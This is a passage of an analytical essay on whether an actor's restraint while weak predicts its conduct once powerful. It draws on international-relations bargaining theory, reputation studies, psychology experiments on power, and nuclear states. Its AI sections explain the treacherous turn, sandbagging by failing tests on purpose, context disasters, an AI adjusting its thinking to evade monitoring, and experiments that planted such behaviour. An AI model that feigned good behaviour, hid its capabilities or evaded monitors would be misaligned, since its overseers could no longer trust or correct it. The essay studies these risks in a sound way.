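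Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that many models of conflict share this mechanism. Bargaining breaks down when the shift in power over one period exceeds the *bargaining surplus*, which is the total to be divided minus what the two sides together could secure by fighting. In the example, the surplus is the 10 a year that a war would destroy, while the shift is worth 27 a year to the rising state. If its chance of winning had risen by less than about 11 percentage points, the states could have stayed at peace. A gain in power is therefore less dangerous when spread over many years.

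Yoder's declining states, described earlier, had to guess at a rising state's hidden aims. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995), by contrast, each side knows exactly what the other wants, and neither side's aims ever change. The declining state fears "the peace it will have to accept" later, even if it doesn't expect an attack. The problem would remain even if a forecaster could prove that the rising state disliked war.

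Fearon's main example is 1914, when German leaders feared that Russia was becoming too strong. Russia might have wanted to promise not to press Austria-Hungary too hard in the Balkans, but it would have had every reason to break that promise once it was stronger. Fearon thinks the fear of Russian growth mainly made German leaders more willing to risk war, and he does not claim that this problem alone caused it. They seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. He also describes a remedy, in which the rising state gives up some of its new strength. For example, European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some as well.

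An actor's rivals may therefore attack before it becomes powerful, so a forecast of how it would use its power has to allow for the chance that it never gains that power.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply the argument to the possibility that the United States will develop very powerful AI well before its rivals. One difficulty, which they call the "power shift" problem, is that a penalty that looks large now may look trivial beside what the United States could gain by breaking its word once it had such AI. But they think the United States can still reassure rivals somewhat, because rivals don't know whether AI can bring dominance, whether the United States will achieve it, or whether the United States would use that dominance against them.

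In the example of the two states, suppose the rising state has only a one-in-three chance of becoming stronger. If it stays weak, it will accept 27 a year and leave the declining state 73. By waiting, the declining state can expect an average of 64 a year, slightly more than the 63 it would get from war, so the uncertainty removes its reason to attack.

People could face the same problem with an AI system. In Mohseni's model, they may halt development of a more capable AI even when both sides could gain from continuing, because the AI can't make a binding commitment to share those gains later. If it could, they would halt only when halting was efficient. Mohseni recommends building ways to enforce such commitments while people still have leverage, because any later bargain would reflect the AI's greater power. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*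 (2026) adds that an AI that expects people to shut it down has more to gain from fighting. People who act on a forecast of hostility may therefore help to cause it.

### Where the numbers come from

The calculation gives a clear answer once a forecaster has the numbers, but modest errors in them can reverse it. Suppose the first state, after its gain in power, has even odds of ending up 70 ahead or 30 behind. It attacks if it weighs gains and losses equally, but holds back if it weighs losses two and a half times as heavily as equal gains. A forecaster therefore needs to know how the actor feels about risk as well as what it wants.

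The forecaster also needs the actor's own estimate of its chances, which may differ from everyone else's. Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, Russian leaders and most European observers thought Russia would almost certainly win a war. Russia refused to compromise because it believed Japan would not dare to attack. According to Fearon, Japan had much better intelligence and put its chances at about 50% if it struck immediately. The Russians had reasoned sensibly from power and interests, but with the wrong value of *p*. Outsiders can also misjudge costs, as many did in 2022 when they thought the costs of invading Ukraine would be too high for Russia.

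Aims are harder still to estimate. Powell quotes a senior British official who, shortly after Germany annexed Austria, thought the annexation might be the first step in an eastward expansion but would not assume it was. In Powell's account, it was only after Hitler occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia that Britain became increasingly sure it could not satisfy him. Ripsman and Levy think British leaders understood the threat well before then. But if Powell is right, Britain learned what Hitler wanted by watching what he did. The most serious problem for the second view is that past choices are often the best evidence of what an actor wants, so a forecaster who has set the actor's record aside may need it again to estimate *B* and *k*.

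Some writers on AI have tried to avoid this problem by arguing that power is useful for almost any goal, so a capable AI will probably seek it whatever else it wants. They call this *instrumental convergence*. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the argument but thinks it may not predict much, because often nobody can tell which of an AI's options would give it more power without knowing its goals. The argument is more useful when an AI has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which would help with nearly any goal. So the second view may need the least information about aims in the most extreme cases, where the record also helps least.

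Even then, an AI might not take the opportunity. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that an agent will not necessarily do what would advance one of its goals, because agents have several goals and may be unwilling to sacrifice the others for it. In the simple model, those other goals would be part of *k*.

Even a forecaster who starts with good estimates faces two further problems. Patell and Guest point out that an actor's preferences can change as it gains power, which they call the "type shift" problem. A forecast based on its old preferences will then fail, just as one based on its record would. The actor may also hide its strength. Mohseni shows that if people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, such an AI may gain by appearing weaker, whether or not it shares their aims.

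Defenders of the second view can reply that it at least makes these assumptions explicit, so people can test each one separately. When Japan attacked, the Russians could see that they had misjudged its chances of winning, even if they had been right about what it wanted. Fearon tests one explanation of war in this way. If leaders' private knowledge of their own military strength often mattered, leaders should have become less confident of winning when an adversary refused to back down. He knew of no clear case in which leaders reasoned like this during a crisis, although they very often changed their minds about an opponent's willingness to fight.

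Lucas similarly defends working from people's aims, calling it harder than extrapolation but "entirely operational". Economists can compare how people responded to several past policies to estimate the aims behind their behaviour. This makes better use of the record than extending it forward, but it only works if conditions varied over that record. If an actor has always been weak, a forecaster may be able to estimate *p* and *c* from its weapons, its alliances and the sanctions it would face, but still have little idea of *k*.

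The forecaster can then at least show how much depends on that one number. In the example, the newly strong state attacks if *k* is below 20, so a forecaster who gives that a 40% chance should also give an attack a 40% chance. Someone who disagrees can say which estimate is wrong. The forecaster could improve the estimate of *k* by looking at how the state has treated neighbours that were already too weak to resist it.

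## Third view: an actor's character survives its gain in power

Under the second view, forecasters still needed an estimate of *k*, the actor's inner reluctance to attack. Forecasters who hold the third view think traits like this belong to the actor's character and last through a gain in power, so they search its record for the few acts that reveal them. They can accept that most good conduct under constraint is uninformative.

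### Past actions as evidence of interests

In his current calculus theory, Press contrasts an adversary's record with its power and interests, and asks which of them leaders rely on. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015), in *Revisiting Reputation*, argue that this is a false choice, because leaders learn about interests partly from past actions. When a country backs down in a crisis, other leaders learn that it cares little about the issue or expects fighting to do it great harm. They may later talk only about the country's interests and never mention the crisis. An archive full of talk about interests is therefore weak evidence that leaders ignored the country's record.

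They also argue that Press studied the wrong moment. During a crisis, leaders concentrate on new information, such as troop movements and the other side's offers. Past conduct should matter more beforehand, when a government is deciding whether to start a dispute.

They tested this with data on 2,332 militarised incidents between 1816 and 2001, ranging from threats of force to wars. For each ordered pair of countries in each year, they recorded whether the first country started a dispute with the second. They gave a country a bad reputation if it had yielded without using force, and a good one if it had fought and won. They left out outcomes that might suggest either weakness or resolve, such as fighting and losing. Each reputation score started at 1 in the year after the dispute and fell by 0.1 a year until it reached zero. They controlled for the countries' strength, distance, alliances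 and form of government.

| Comparison | Chance of a new challenge |
|---|---|
| Yielded last year, compared with not yielding in ten years | over 2.5 times as high |
| The same, allowing for how many disputes the country had been in | over twice as high |
| The same, leaving out challenges from the country it yielded to | about 60% higher |
| Yielded over territory last year, counting only new challenges over territory | over 15 times as high |
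| No military victory in ten years, compared with a victory last year | 50% higher |

The link between yielding and new challenges persisted in comparisons of each pair of countries only with itself at other times, so lasting differences between pairs cannot explain it. But a temporarily weak country might both yield and attract challengers, and a yearly index of national strength could miss that weakness.

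Yielding in other kinds of dispute had a much smaller and statistically insignificant effect on new challenges over territory. Observers seem to apply what they learn mainly to similar disputes. A newly armed state's conduct in trade disputes would probably do little to change what its neighbours expect at a contested border.

These results show that observers use the record, but not that they are right to. To find that out, researchers would have to check whether countries that had yielded once were more likely to yield again. In two of Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's examples, leaders relied on the record and forecast badly. Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister reasoned that Britain had negotiated over colonial questions ever since the Suez crisis of 1956, most recently in Rhodesia. Britain sent a task force because, as Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo explain in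 *What American Credibility Myth?* (2016), the British did not think of the Falklands as a colony, so Argentina had used the wrong reference class. Saddam Hussein, whom American forces overthrew in 2003, had doubted that the United States would accept heavy casualties to remove him, because it had left Lebanon after losing marines in 1983 and had stopped short of Baghdad in 1991.

Two examples are too few to show how often such forecasts fail. But this research is also limited because it measures willingness to fight. People worried about a newly powerful actor mostly want to know whether it will hold back, and restraint may not be a lasting trait even if resolve is.

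### When the leader changes too

A state or company may change leaders around the time it gains power, so a forecaster has to ask whether its record reflects its own character or its leader's. In *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics*, Renshon, Dafoe and Huth tested how much of a country's record people attribute to the country and how much to its leader. They gave 1,804 American online workers a short account of a territorial dispute between Country A and Country B. They randomly varied whether A had stood firm or backed down in earlier crises, and whether its current leader had been in charge then. They also varied how much control the leader had over foreign policy, and which country was stronger.

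Participants who read that A had stood firm before put the chance that it would do so again at 80% on average, compared with 35% for those who read that it had backed down. Past conduct had a similar effect whichever country was stronger. When A's leader had complete control, past conduct moved estimates by 51 points if it occurred under the same leader and by 28 if it occurred under a predecessor, so a change of leader removed nearly half of the effect. The reduction was smaller in a second experiment, which used a detailed story about a confrontation between Iran and the United States. In both experiments, the leader's own record mattered more when the leader had more influence over policy. But neither story described a country that had just become stronger, so the experiments don't show how people would treat a record from before a gain in power.

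The political scientist Danielle Lupton puts more weight on individual leaders. Debs, Blankenship and colleagues (2023), in *Roundtable Review 14-12*, discuss her book *Reputation for Resolve*, which reports two sets of experiments. In the first, participants followed a dispute with a foreign leader through three stages. At each stage they chose whether to read about the leader's words and actions or about background facts such as the stakes and the type of government. They relied mainly on the leader's words and actions, and a leader who seemed tough at the start kept much of that reputation even after sending mixed signals. In the second set, a new leader took over. Participants gave some weight to the state's earlier behaviour but judged the new leader mostly on his or her own conduct.

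One reviewer, Kathleen Powers, points out that participants became less curious as the first experiment went on. Almost 87% opened the leader's early statements, but only 45% looked at the leader's behaviour in the last stage. The results on later behaviour therefore describe the participants who chose to look. Lupton also finds evidence of lasting first impressions in Soviet documents. After the failed Bay of Pigs invasion in April 1961, Khrushchev thought Kennedy lacked resolve, and he held this view until the Cuban Missile Crisis in October 1962.

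*Revisiting Reputation* gives more weight to the state. Its estimates of the effect of yielding were statistically indistinguishable whether or not the leader who had yielded was still in office. In a separate study of the timing of international crises, Lupton found that both leaders and states were less likely to face later aggression if they had responded firmly. Her summary on Women Also Know Stuff, a directory of women in political science, describes the effect as more consistent for leaders. These studies suggest that observers attribute a country's record partly to the state and partly to its leader, but they don't establish how much observers attribute to each.

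A forecaster can allow for this uncertainty. In the earlier example, a record of twenty compliant acts lowered the chance of a violation from 31% to 20%. If the actor is a government with a new leader, and the forecaster thinks it equally likely that the record reflected the old leader or the government's lasting institutions, the chance of a violation is about 25%. The new leader's first acts would add useful evidence, but they may be partly for show, since early impressions last and so give new leaders a particular reason to look tough at the start.

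The same reasoning applies to companies. If a founder made every important decision and then sold the company, the buyer's record is probably a better guide to the company's future behavior than the company's own record. The company's record is more informative if a long-serving board made the decisions. Renshon and colleagues expect a country's record to count for more when its successive leaders have similar backgrounds, and the same may be true of companies that promote from within.

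### Experiments on people given power

*Does power corrupt or enable?* (DeCelles et al., 2012) tested whether power changes people's morals or reveals the morals they already have. It measured *moral identity*, which is how central being fair, kind and honest is to a person's sense of self. In a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment, people with a weak moral identity were more likely to act selfishly when they felt powerful, while people with a strong one were less likely to. Feeling powerful made people with a strong moral identity more aware of moral issues and the others less aware.

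Nautilus' *Why Power Brings Out Your True Self* (2017) describes a similar result. Dutch students in groups of four could take tokens from a shared pool of 400, knowing that the researchers would double whatever remained and divide it equally. Competitive and individualistic students took more when the researchers told them they were the group's leader. Cooperative students took no more as leaders than as followers.

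Nautilus concludes that people who gain power won't behave dramatically differently. But in both experiments some people did behave differently, and how they changed depended on their values. The results therefore better support the idea that character persists than the idea that conduct stays the same. A forecaster who had seen these people only when they lacked power might not have known which would become more selfish.

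Later work gives this idea mixed support. The laboratory experiment by DeCelles and colleagues used *priming*, a short task meant to make people feel powerful, but such tasks don't always work. In two of the three preregistered studies in *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?*, common priming methods did not significantly change how powerful people felt.

*Cheating at the Top* (Kim and Guinote, 2021) studied a different trait, dominance, measured as forceful and assertive behaviour towards other people. In one of its five studies, 179 employees threw a virtual die five times and reported the total, which the researchers had fixed at 12. Anyone who reported 14 or more would qualify for well-paid extra work, and 35% lied. People with senior jobs lied more often, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for dominance.

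Giving people power at random did not make them more dishonest. In one study, students assigned to be managers of an imaginary art gallery were slightly less willing to excuse dishonesty than students assigned to be assistants. In another, working adults wrote about a time when they had power or a time when someone had power over them. The exercise changed how powerful they felt, but the two groups exaggerated their scores on a set of puzzles about equally.

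Dominant people also held more of the powerful jobs, so dishonesty among people in those jobs may partly reflect who gets them. This fits the third view, though a senior job might also make people more dominant. A study of Covid-19 rule-breaking is harder to reconcile with that view, because it found that dominance was linked to more rule-breaking only among people who supervised others at work. If that pattern is real, a forecaster watching these people before their promotions would have learned nothing from how well they followed rules. However, the difference between supervisors and non-supervisors narrowly missed statistical significance, and three of the other studies found no such pattern.

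Other researchers find that power itself changes people. *Does power corrupt the mind?*, by Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues, reports that power affected 445 students' moral reasoning and how selfishly they behaved. The researchers also worry that participants in earlier experiments may have guessed what was expected of them. The University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism* reports that power can make people more entitled and exploitative when it goes to those who want it most. That would be a serious problem for the third view, because people who badly want power are probably more likely to get it.

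None of these experiments gave anyone much power. They are reasonable evidence that people respond to power differently depending on their values, but weak evidence about how a government would behave after building nuclear weapons.

### Which past acts reveal character

A forecaster learns most about an actor's character when the actor gives up something by holding back. In the second view's example, a state valued seizing a province at 100 and the losses from any attempt at 30. Suppose a forecaster thinks the state's reluctance, *k*, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 40. New weapons then raise the chance of a successful attack to 0.5. An attack now has an expected net gain of 20, so the state will hold back only if *k* is above 20. The forecaster puts the chance of that at 50%. Decades of peace while the chance of success was only 0.2 would not change this figure, because an attack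 would have had an expected net loss even if the state had no reluctance.

Now suppose the chance of success had once reached 0.45 and the state still did not attack. It passed up an expected net gain of 15, so its *k* must be at least 15. Four-fifths of the range from 15 to 40 lies above 20, so the chance of restraint rises to 80%.

An actor's conduct after an earlier, smaller gain in power is therefore some of the best evidence a forecaster can have, but it becomes less useful as the next gain gets larger. If the new weapons had raised the chance of success to 0.65, the expected net gain from an attack would be 35, and the chance of restraint would be only 20%, even given the earlier restraint.

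Brian Blankenship, another of the book's reviewers, similarly says that standing firm over a minor issue or against a stronger opponent may be especially informative about a leader's resolve, because a less determined leader would probably have given way. In Nautilus, the psychologist Melissa Williams suggests looking at whether what politicians did before running for office served themselves or a wider group. They had less reason then to try to impress voters.

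However, an ambitious actor has the most reason to fake the acts that observers find most convincing. Blankenship notes that a leader might fight over something unimportant just to discourage future challengers. A state might likewise give up a small conquest so that its rivals don't stop it from becoming stronger. Suppose a state with a *k* below 15 would have held back for this reason half the time when its chance of success was 0.45. Seeing a state hold back at 0.45 then raises the chance that it will hold back at 0.5 to only about 62%, instead of 80%. If a state with a *k* below 15 would always have held back at 0.45, the chance stays at 50%.

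Hostile actors that become powerful will tend to be the ones that hid their aims well. Rivals try to stop states that reveal hostile aims early, and voters or company boards may reject candidates who seem dangerous.

An opportunist benefits from holding back only if it expects to gain more later than it gives up now, so there is still a limit to how much restraint it will fake. A forecaster should therefore give most weight to large sacrifices, especially those an actor made when it had no reason to expect more power. But the more power an actor expects to gain, the larger the sacrifices it can make for appearances and gain overall.

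## Fourth view: restraint while weak says little about conduct when strong

Because even restraint that requires sacrifice can be for show, people who hold the fourth view prepare for what an actor could do rather than trying to forecast what it will do. Military planners call this planning by capability instead of intention. If a neighbouring state acquires missiles that can reach the capital, the planner works out how much damage they could do and what it would cost to limit it. The planner does this even if the neighbour has been friendly for forty years, because a new government could change the neighbour's intentions within weeks and would still have the missiles.

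Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) point out in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* that the Netherlands builds its dykes for extreme sea levels, including some beyond the historical record, rather than for the average. Unlike the sea, a rising actor might show restraint in order to persuade others to lower their defences.

### The treacherous turn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known version of this argument in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI systems far more capable than people. Critics of such worries had suggested keeping a new AI in a closed test environment and releasing it only after it had behaved well for long enough. Bostrom replied that a hostile AI would behave well there too. His argument runs roughly as follows:

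1. An AI has aims that conflict with people's.
2. While it is weak, people can shut it down or change its aims, and they will if they discover the conflict.
3. The AI understands this and can plan far ahead.
4. It will therefore get more of what it wants by acting as a friendly AI would until people can no longer stop it.
5. A friendly AI would also behave well, so good behaviour while weak doesn't show which kind of AI people have built.
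6. Once opposition can no longer stop the hostile AI, it gains nothing by pretending and acts on its real aims.

The argument shows only that an AI's good conduct while it is weak is poor evidence against hostile aims, not that any AI has such aims. Bostrom gives a separate argument for expecting conflict between AI and people. He thinks a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, and that instrumental convergence would probably lead it to take resources that people need.

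LessWrong's *Treacherous Turn* explains why an AI's conduct could change abruptly. Below some level of capability, an AI does best by cooperating and trading with others, and above it the AI can get more by force. A small gain near that level could therefore change its conduct more than a much larger gain earlier. The same can happen with people. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compares the treacherous turn to *King Lear*, in which the two older daughters profess boundless love for their father only while it serves their goals.

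The AI must also be able to keep up the pretence. LessWrong quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who argued in 2016 that a system with limited resources would find it much easier to learn human values than to fake them, because maintaining a web of lies quickly gets complicated. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes an attempt to produce a treacherous turn by training agents in simple environments that rewarded one, with a signal or another agent playing the observer. No agent learned to make such a turn by itself, although the researchers could easily plant the behaviour by tampering with the training data. Agents this simple probably couldn't work out how an observer would react, so the result is weak evidence about systems that can.

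Bostrom adds that an AI might hide its strength, as in Mohseni's model, by failing hard tests on purpose. This is also a problem for planning based on capability, because people can't prepare for abilities they don't know about.

### Bad behaviour without deceit

A system can also behave well while weak and badly when strong without hiding anything. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the term *context disaster* for any case where good behaviour during development does not carry over to a more powerful system. *Context disaster*, an article on Arbital, a reference site about AI and mathematics, separates cases that involve deceit from those that don't.

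In its main example, programmers train an AI to make people smile. At first, the AI can do this only by performing its tasks well. Later, it gains the ability to give people heroin, and eventually to turn all the matter it can reach into microscopic smiling faces. At every stage, it picks whatever produces the most smiles.

Suppose an AI's goal is to produce as many smiles as possible. Doing its tasks well produces 100 smiles and is worth +10 to people, where zero means never having run the AI. Giving people heroin produces 1,000 smiles and is worth −50. While the AI has only the first option, observers see a beneficial system. Once it gains the second option, it becomes harmful, although its goal hasn't changed.

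Arbital states this more generally. Let *U* be the score the AI maximises and *V* the value of the outcome to people. A context disaster without deceit happens when the highest-*U* option in a narrow set has positive *V*, but the highest-*U* option in a wider set has negative *V*. In this case, the AI expects its early choices to be good for people. In a treacherous turn, it already expects its plan to end badly for them while they still expect it to end well.

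Questioning even a perfectly honest AI might not help, because it may not have thought of the harmful option yet. The smile-maker's character stays the same after it gains power, consistent with the third view. Observers still get the forecast wrong, because the goals "please people" and "produce smiles" would have led to the same acts during the whole time they were watching.

Correcting individual mistakes may not remove the goal behind them. In Arbital's example, an AI learns to make people smile by tickling them, and the programmers stop it. It still wants smiles, and with more options it may find another bad way to get them, such as giving people heroin. If by then it also understands that the programmers would change its goal if they saw it do this, it has a reason to wait until they can't, which would make its behavior a treacherous turn rather than an honest mistake.

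Arbital compares this kind of forecasting to drawing balls from one barrel to learn about another. The draws are informative if the two barrels are similar, so the forecaster has to judge how closely an actor's situation before its gain in power resembles its situation afterwards.

### Tests that nobody can safely run

The only way to see directly how an actor behaves when it can do irreversible damage is to give it that power, and if it misused the power, people would have no chance to correct their mistake. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, calls this difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers can test an AI in situations where bad behaviour would do little harm. However many of these tests they run, they still have to infer what it would do in situations where it could permanently escape human control.

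Carlsmith doesn't think this makes the inference hopeless. He is confident that his best friend Bob wouldn't kill him given the chance, even if Bob has never had that chance. He also points out that engineers get some complex projects, such as the moon landing, right on the first attempt that matters. An AI also needs to behave well only in the dangerous situations it will actually meet.

Carlsmith also describes how developers could practise predicting whether an AI's restraint will carry over to new situations. Suppose an AI has a button that would give it more computing power, which would help with almost any task, and developers train it not to press the button. They then check that it still holds back when it meets fans of American football teams that were absent from its training, such as the Jets, the Patriots and the Bills. If it does, they have good reason to expect the same when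 it first meets fans of the Miami Dolphins. This prediction depends on one group of fans being much like another, and on Carlsmith's assumption that the AI isn't trying to mislead anyone. Gaining a real chance to seize power may be a different sort of change from meeting a new group of fans. Safe tests also become scarcer as an AI becomes more capable, because it can do serious damage in more situations.

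Carlsmith advises developers not to increase an AI's abilities and its dangerous opportunities at the same time. In his analogy, a very nice person gets the chance to kill you and steal your money, and their behavior is harder to predict if they have first taken a new intelligence-enhancing drug. Developers should likewise test a more capable AI thoroughly before it has any dangerous options. Observers of a rising state can rarely arrange such a test, since a nuclear weapon is both a new ability and a new opportunity.

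Carlsmith considers it an open question how hard the remaining extrapolation is. He thinks ruling out deceit is probably the hardest part of the problem, but he would still be quite concerned if developers had managed it. He isn't sure there is a principled way to foresee every problem that new abilities will bring. This supports a weaker claim than the treacherous turn does, namely that nobody yet knows whether good behaviour in safe tests is strong or weak evidence of good behaviour later.

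### Extreme outcomes and false alarms

People who can't tell how a powerful actor will behave have to decide how much to spend on precautions that may prove unnecessary. Nassim Taleb and Philip Tetlock disagree about how much forecasts can help with that decision. Taleb is a former options trader who writes about rare events, and Tetlock is a psychologist who helped lead the team that won the forecasting tournament described earlier.

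Taleb and his co-authors are concerned with *fat-tailed* risks, such as wars and pandemics, in which a few extreme events account for most of the total harm, so past averages are a poor guide. They calculate that when a fifth of the cases account for four-fifths of the total, a forecaster would need a hundred trillion observations to estimate the average as reliably as thirty observations would allow for a bell curve. They also argue that waiting for evidence of a disaster usually means acting too late. Where survival is at stake and harm can multiply through a whole system, they want "evidence of no harm" before people relax. They call the use of forecasting tournaments to assess extreme risks a "masquerade".

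Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, in *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022), reply that their programme never had that purpose. It was meant to improve intelligence analysts' answers to questions that events would soon settle, and it used questions with roughly a 10% to 90% chance of a yes. They think the two programmes are compatible, because any warning system has to trade hits against false alarms. A skilled forecaster who catches half of the real threats also raises an alarm in 16% of the harmless cases. To catch 84% of the threats, the same forecaster must accept a false-alarm rate of 50%, and to catch 99%, a rate of 90%. For ordinary forecasters, the three false-alarm rates are 31%, 67% and 96%. Tetlock's programme tries to reduce the false alarms needed to catch a given share of threats, while Taleb wants people to accept more false alarms to avoid missing a catastrophe.

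### When precaution is worth its false alarms

In this invented example, the best choice depends on how much damage an attack would do. Suppose a newly powerful actor has a 5% chance of attacking, and a precaution costs 1 and prevents all the damage. The table uses the skilled forecaster's hit and false-alarm rates to give the expected total cost of precautions and damage for attacks of four sizes.

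| Policy | Damage of 10 | Damage of 50 | Damage of 100 | Damage of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never take the precaution | 0.50 | 2.50 | 5.00 | 50.00 |
| Act on alarms that catch 50% of threats | **0.43** | 1.43 | 2.68 | 25.18 |
| Act on alarms that catch 84% | 0.60 | **0.92** | 1.32 | 8.52 |
| Act on alarms that catch 99% | 0.91 | 0.93 | **0.95** | 1.40 |
| Always take the precaution | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | **1.00** |

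As the possible damage grows, it makes sense to accept more false alarms. When the damage is 1,000, the best policy is to ignore the forecaster and always take the precaution, although 95% of the precautions will prove unnecessary. Forecasting skill helps more when the damage is moderate. When the damage is 10, acting on an ordinary forecaster's alarms is worse than never acting, while acting on a skilled forecaster's alarms is slightly better. These accuracy rates may be too favourable for a threat with only a 5% chance, and Tetlock and his co-authors admit that nobody has tested whether their methods work for rare catastrophes.

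Even the policy of always acting depends on a probability. With damage of 1,000, it beats never acting only if the chance of an attack is above 0.1%. The planner doesn't need to know whether the chance is 2% or 10%, but she needs some reason to think it isn't one in a million. Tetlock and his co-authors make the same point about precaution in general. Without some judgement of probability, anyone with a frightening story could veto any technology, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider. *Hayek on complexity, uncertainty and pandemic response* adds that guarding against every possible catastrophe might cost as much as the catastrophes themselves.

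Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, reject the proposed reconciliation and say that the language of false positives isn't useful for this kind of risk. Their main objection is that forecasting whether harm will pass some threshold says nothing about how far it will go. Let *P*ₓ be the probability that the harm exceeds *x*. The contribution to expected harm from events above a threshold *K* is

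K × P_K + ∫ P_x dx, with the integral running from K to infinity

The first term counts each such event as if it only just reached the threshold, and the second adds the excess above it. In a standard fat-tailed model, *P*ₓ falls in proportion to x^(−α), and the sum comes to K × P_K × α/(α − 1) when α is above 1. Suppose two forecasters agree that there is a 1% chance of a war that kills more than a million people, but one uses an α of 2 and the other an α of 1.1. Such wars add 20,000 expected deaths in the first forecast and 110,000 in the second, so the forecasters could both be exactly right about the 1% and still disagree greatly about how much to spend on prevention.

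This is a good objection to the table, which treats the size of the damage as known, but it doesn't make probabilities useless. Tetlock and his co-authors ask what a prudent American president would have done if warnings in late 2019 had raised the estimated chance of a pandemic from 1% to 10%. Taleb and colleagues ask whether refining the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would matter in practice. Both sides can be right about their own example. If a precaution is worth taking whenever the chance exceeds 5%, going from 1% to 10% changes the decision and going from 15% to 17% doesn't.

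Taleb and Tetlock had tried to settle their differences in a 2013 paper, *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, which separates yes-or-no predictions from exposures whose size varies. Tetlock now cites it as an acknowledgement that their programmes complement each other, while Taleb takes the opposite meaning from it.

### Whether any evidence could count against it

If a hostile actor would behave just like a friendly one, it is hard to see what could show that an actor is safe. In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, the legal scholar John Danaher compares Bostrom's argument to a defence of belief in God which holds that seemingly pointless suffering may serve a purpose beyond human understanding. If either argument is right, people can't infer how things are from how they seem. And if an AI might also hide its abilities, a dangerous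 one might already exist. In 2015, Danaher gave Google's self-driving car and IBM's quiz-playing Watson as mock candidates. He thinks people must either revise Bostrom's argument, because its implications are absurd, or take it seriously enough to halt AI research altogether.

Yudkowsky replies, in a passage Arbital quotes, that some kinds of evidence are worthless against a strategic opponent. Suppose someone is due to give you a billion dollars on Wednesday, in a deal that would let a con man steal ten billion from you. Getting five-dollar bills from them on Tuesday wouldn't show that they were honest, because a con man would hand them over too. The evidence has to come from somewhere else, such as a permanent record of an AI's thinking that would catch its first intention to hide its thoughts. This answers Danaher only if people can trust such a record. Bostrom suggests that a clever enough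 AI might realise people were monitoring it and adjust its thinking accordingly.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes a similar complaint in its title. It says that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lacks the evidence the book's title leads readers to expect. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, takes the danger seriously but thinks people worried about AI often treat bad behaviour as a sign that AI is hard to make safe without treating good behaviour as a sign that it is easy.

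He is right that it is inconsistent to treat a failed test as informative while saying that a pass should change nothing. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that an AI is hostile, and that testing would expose a hostile AI one time in ten and never flag a friendly one. If the AI failed, she would be certain it was hostile, so a pass has to lower her estimate, though only to about 28%.

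The idea of a treacherous turn can also be tested on weaker systems. If hostile aims are common, some AI systems should have such aims before they can hide them well, and should sometimes reveal them. If AI systems kept becoming more capable and this never happened, that would count against the view. *The AI Risk Spectrum* argues that current systems already show the separate abilities a treacherous turn would need, such as deception and strategic planning.

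### The costs of suspecting everyone

The argument also applies to far more than AI. A newly promoted manager, a growing company and a democracy building up its navy have all behaved well under constraint, and all might have been waiting until they had the power to behave differently. If restraint while weak is no evidence of later conduct, the fourth view gives people no way to tell these actors apart, and people can't guard against all of them equally.

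Its defenders can reply that cases with the same evidence can still differ in how much harm is possible. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo limit their demand for precaution to harms that multiply through a whole system, and a bad manager can't do that kind of damage. People also know a good deal about how managers behave after promotion, because they have watched many of them. Carlsmith can trust Bob partly because most people have had chances to kill a friend and very few have done so. No such record exists for AI systems or people with the power to take over the world, and Carlsmith thinks choosing a person to hold that power would raise many of the same difficulties.

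Precautions can also create the hostility they are meant to guard against, a more practical worry that came up under the second view. In games reported in *M-CARE* (2026), copies of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model cooperated with each other in every round. When Sonnet faced another Claude model with aggressive instructions, it never defected first, but both models still defected in 56 rounds and both cooperated in only 46. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) quotes a Google Gemini model that defected because, after eight rounds of mutual defection, it predicted another. These games were played only for points, but states that arm against each other can get stuck in the same way.

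The calculation should include the risk that a precaution provokes the actor. In the earlier example, with damage of 100 and a 5% chance of attack, doing nothing has an expected cost of 5. Suppose the precaution still costs 1 but prevents only 80% of the damage. If the chance of attack stays at 5%, the total expected cost falls to 2. If the actor takes the precaution as a threat and the chance rises to 20%, the total is 5 again, and above 20% the precaution is worse than doing nothing.

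Planners can reduce this problem by choosing precautions that don't threaten the actor. Bomb shelters protect a population without endangering anyone else, while a plan to destroy a neighbour's missiles before it can fire them gives the neighbour a reason to fire first. Carlsmith also suggests giving a hostile AI incentives that would make it rational to reveal its aims. An AI that expects people to delete it once they learn its aims has a strong reason to keep pretending, but it might admit to them if people could credibly offer it something better.

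## Do gains in power change conduct? States that acquired nuclear weapons

All four views depend on how much a gain in power changes conduct, and states that built nuclear weapons provide some of the best evidence on this. The gain is very large and comes within a few years, while the state's geography and political institutions usually stay the same. An observer can compare the state's conduct just before and just after it got the weapons, and slow-moving causes can't explain an abrupt change between the two.

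It is not always clear when a state acquired nuclear weapons. Britain tested a bomb in 1952 but couldn't reliably deliver one to the Soviet Union until 1955. Pakistan first tested in 1998 but had a nuclear capability about ten years earlier. In *Nuclear Reactions*, a book on how new nuclear states behave, Bell (2021) argues that the right date is when a state can use its weapons in the way it intends to. This is sensible, but it leaves researchers some choice of date, which can determine whether a change in conduct appears to come before or after the weapons.

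### Six ways conduct might change

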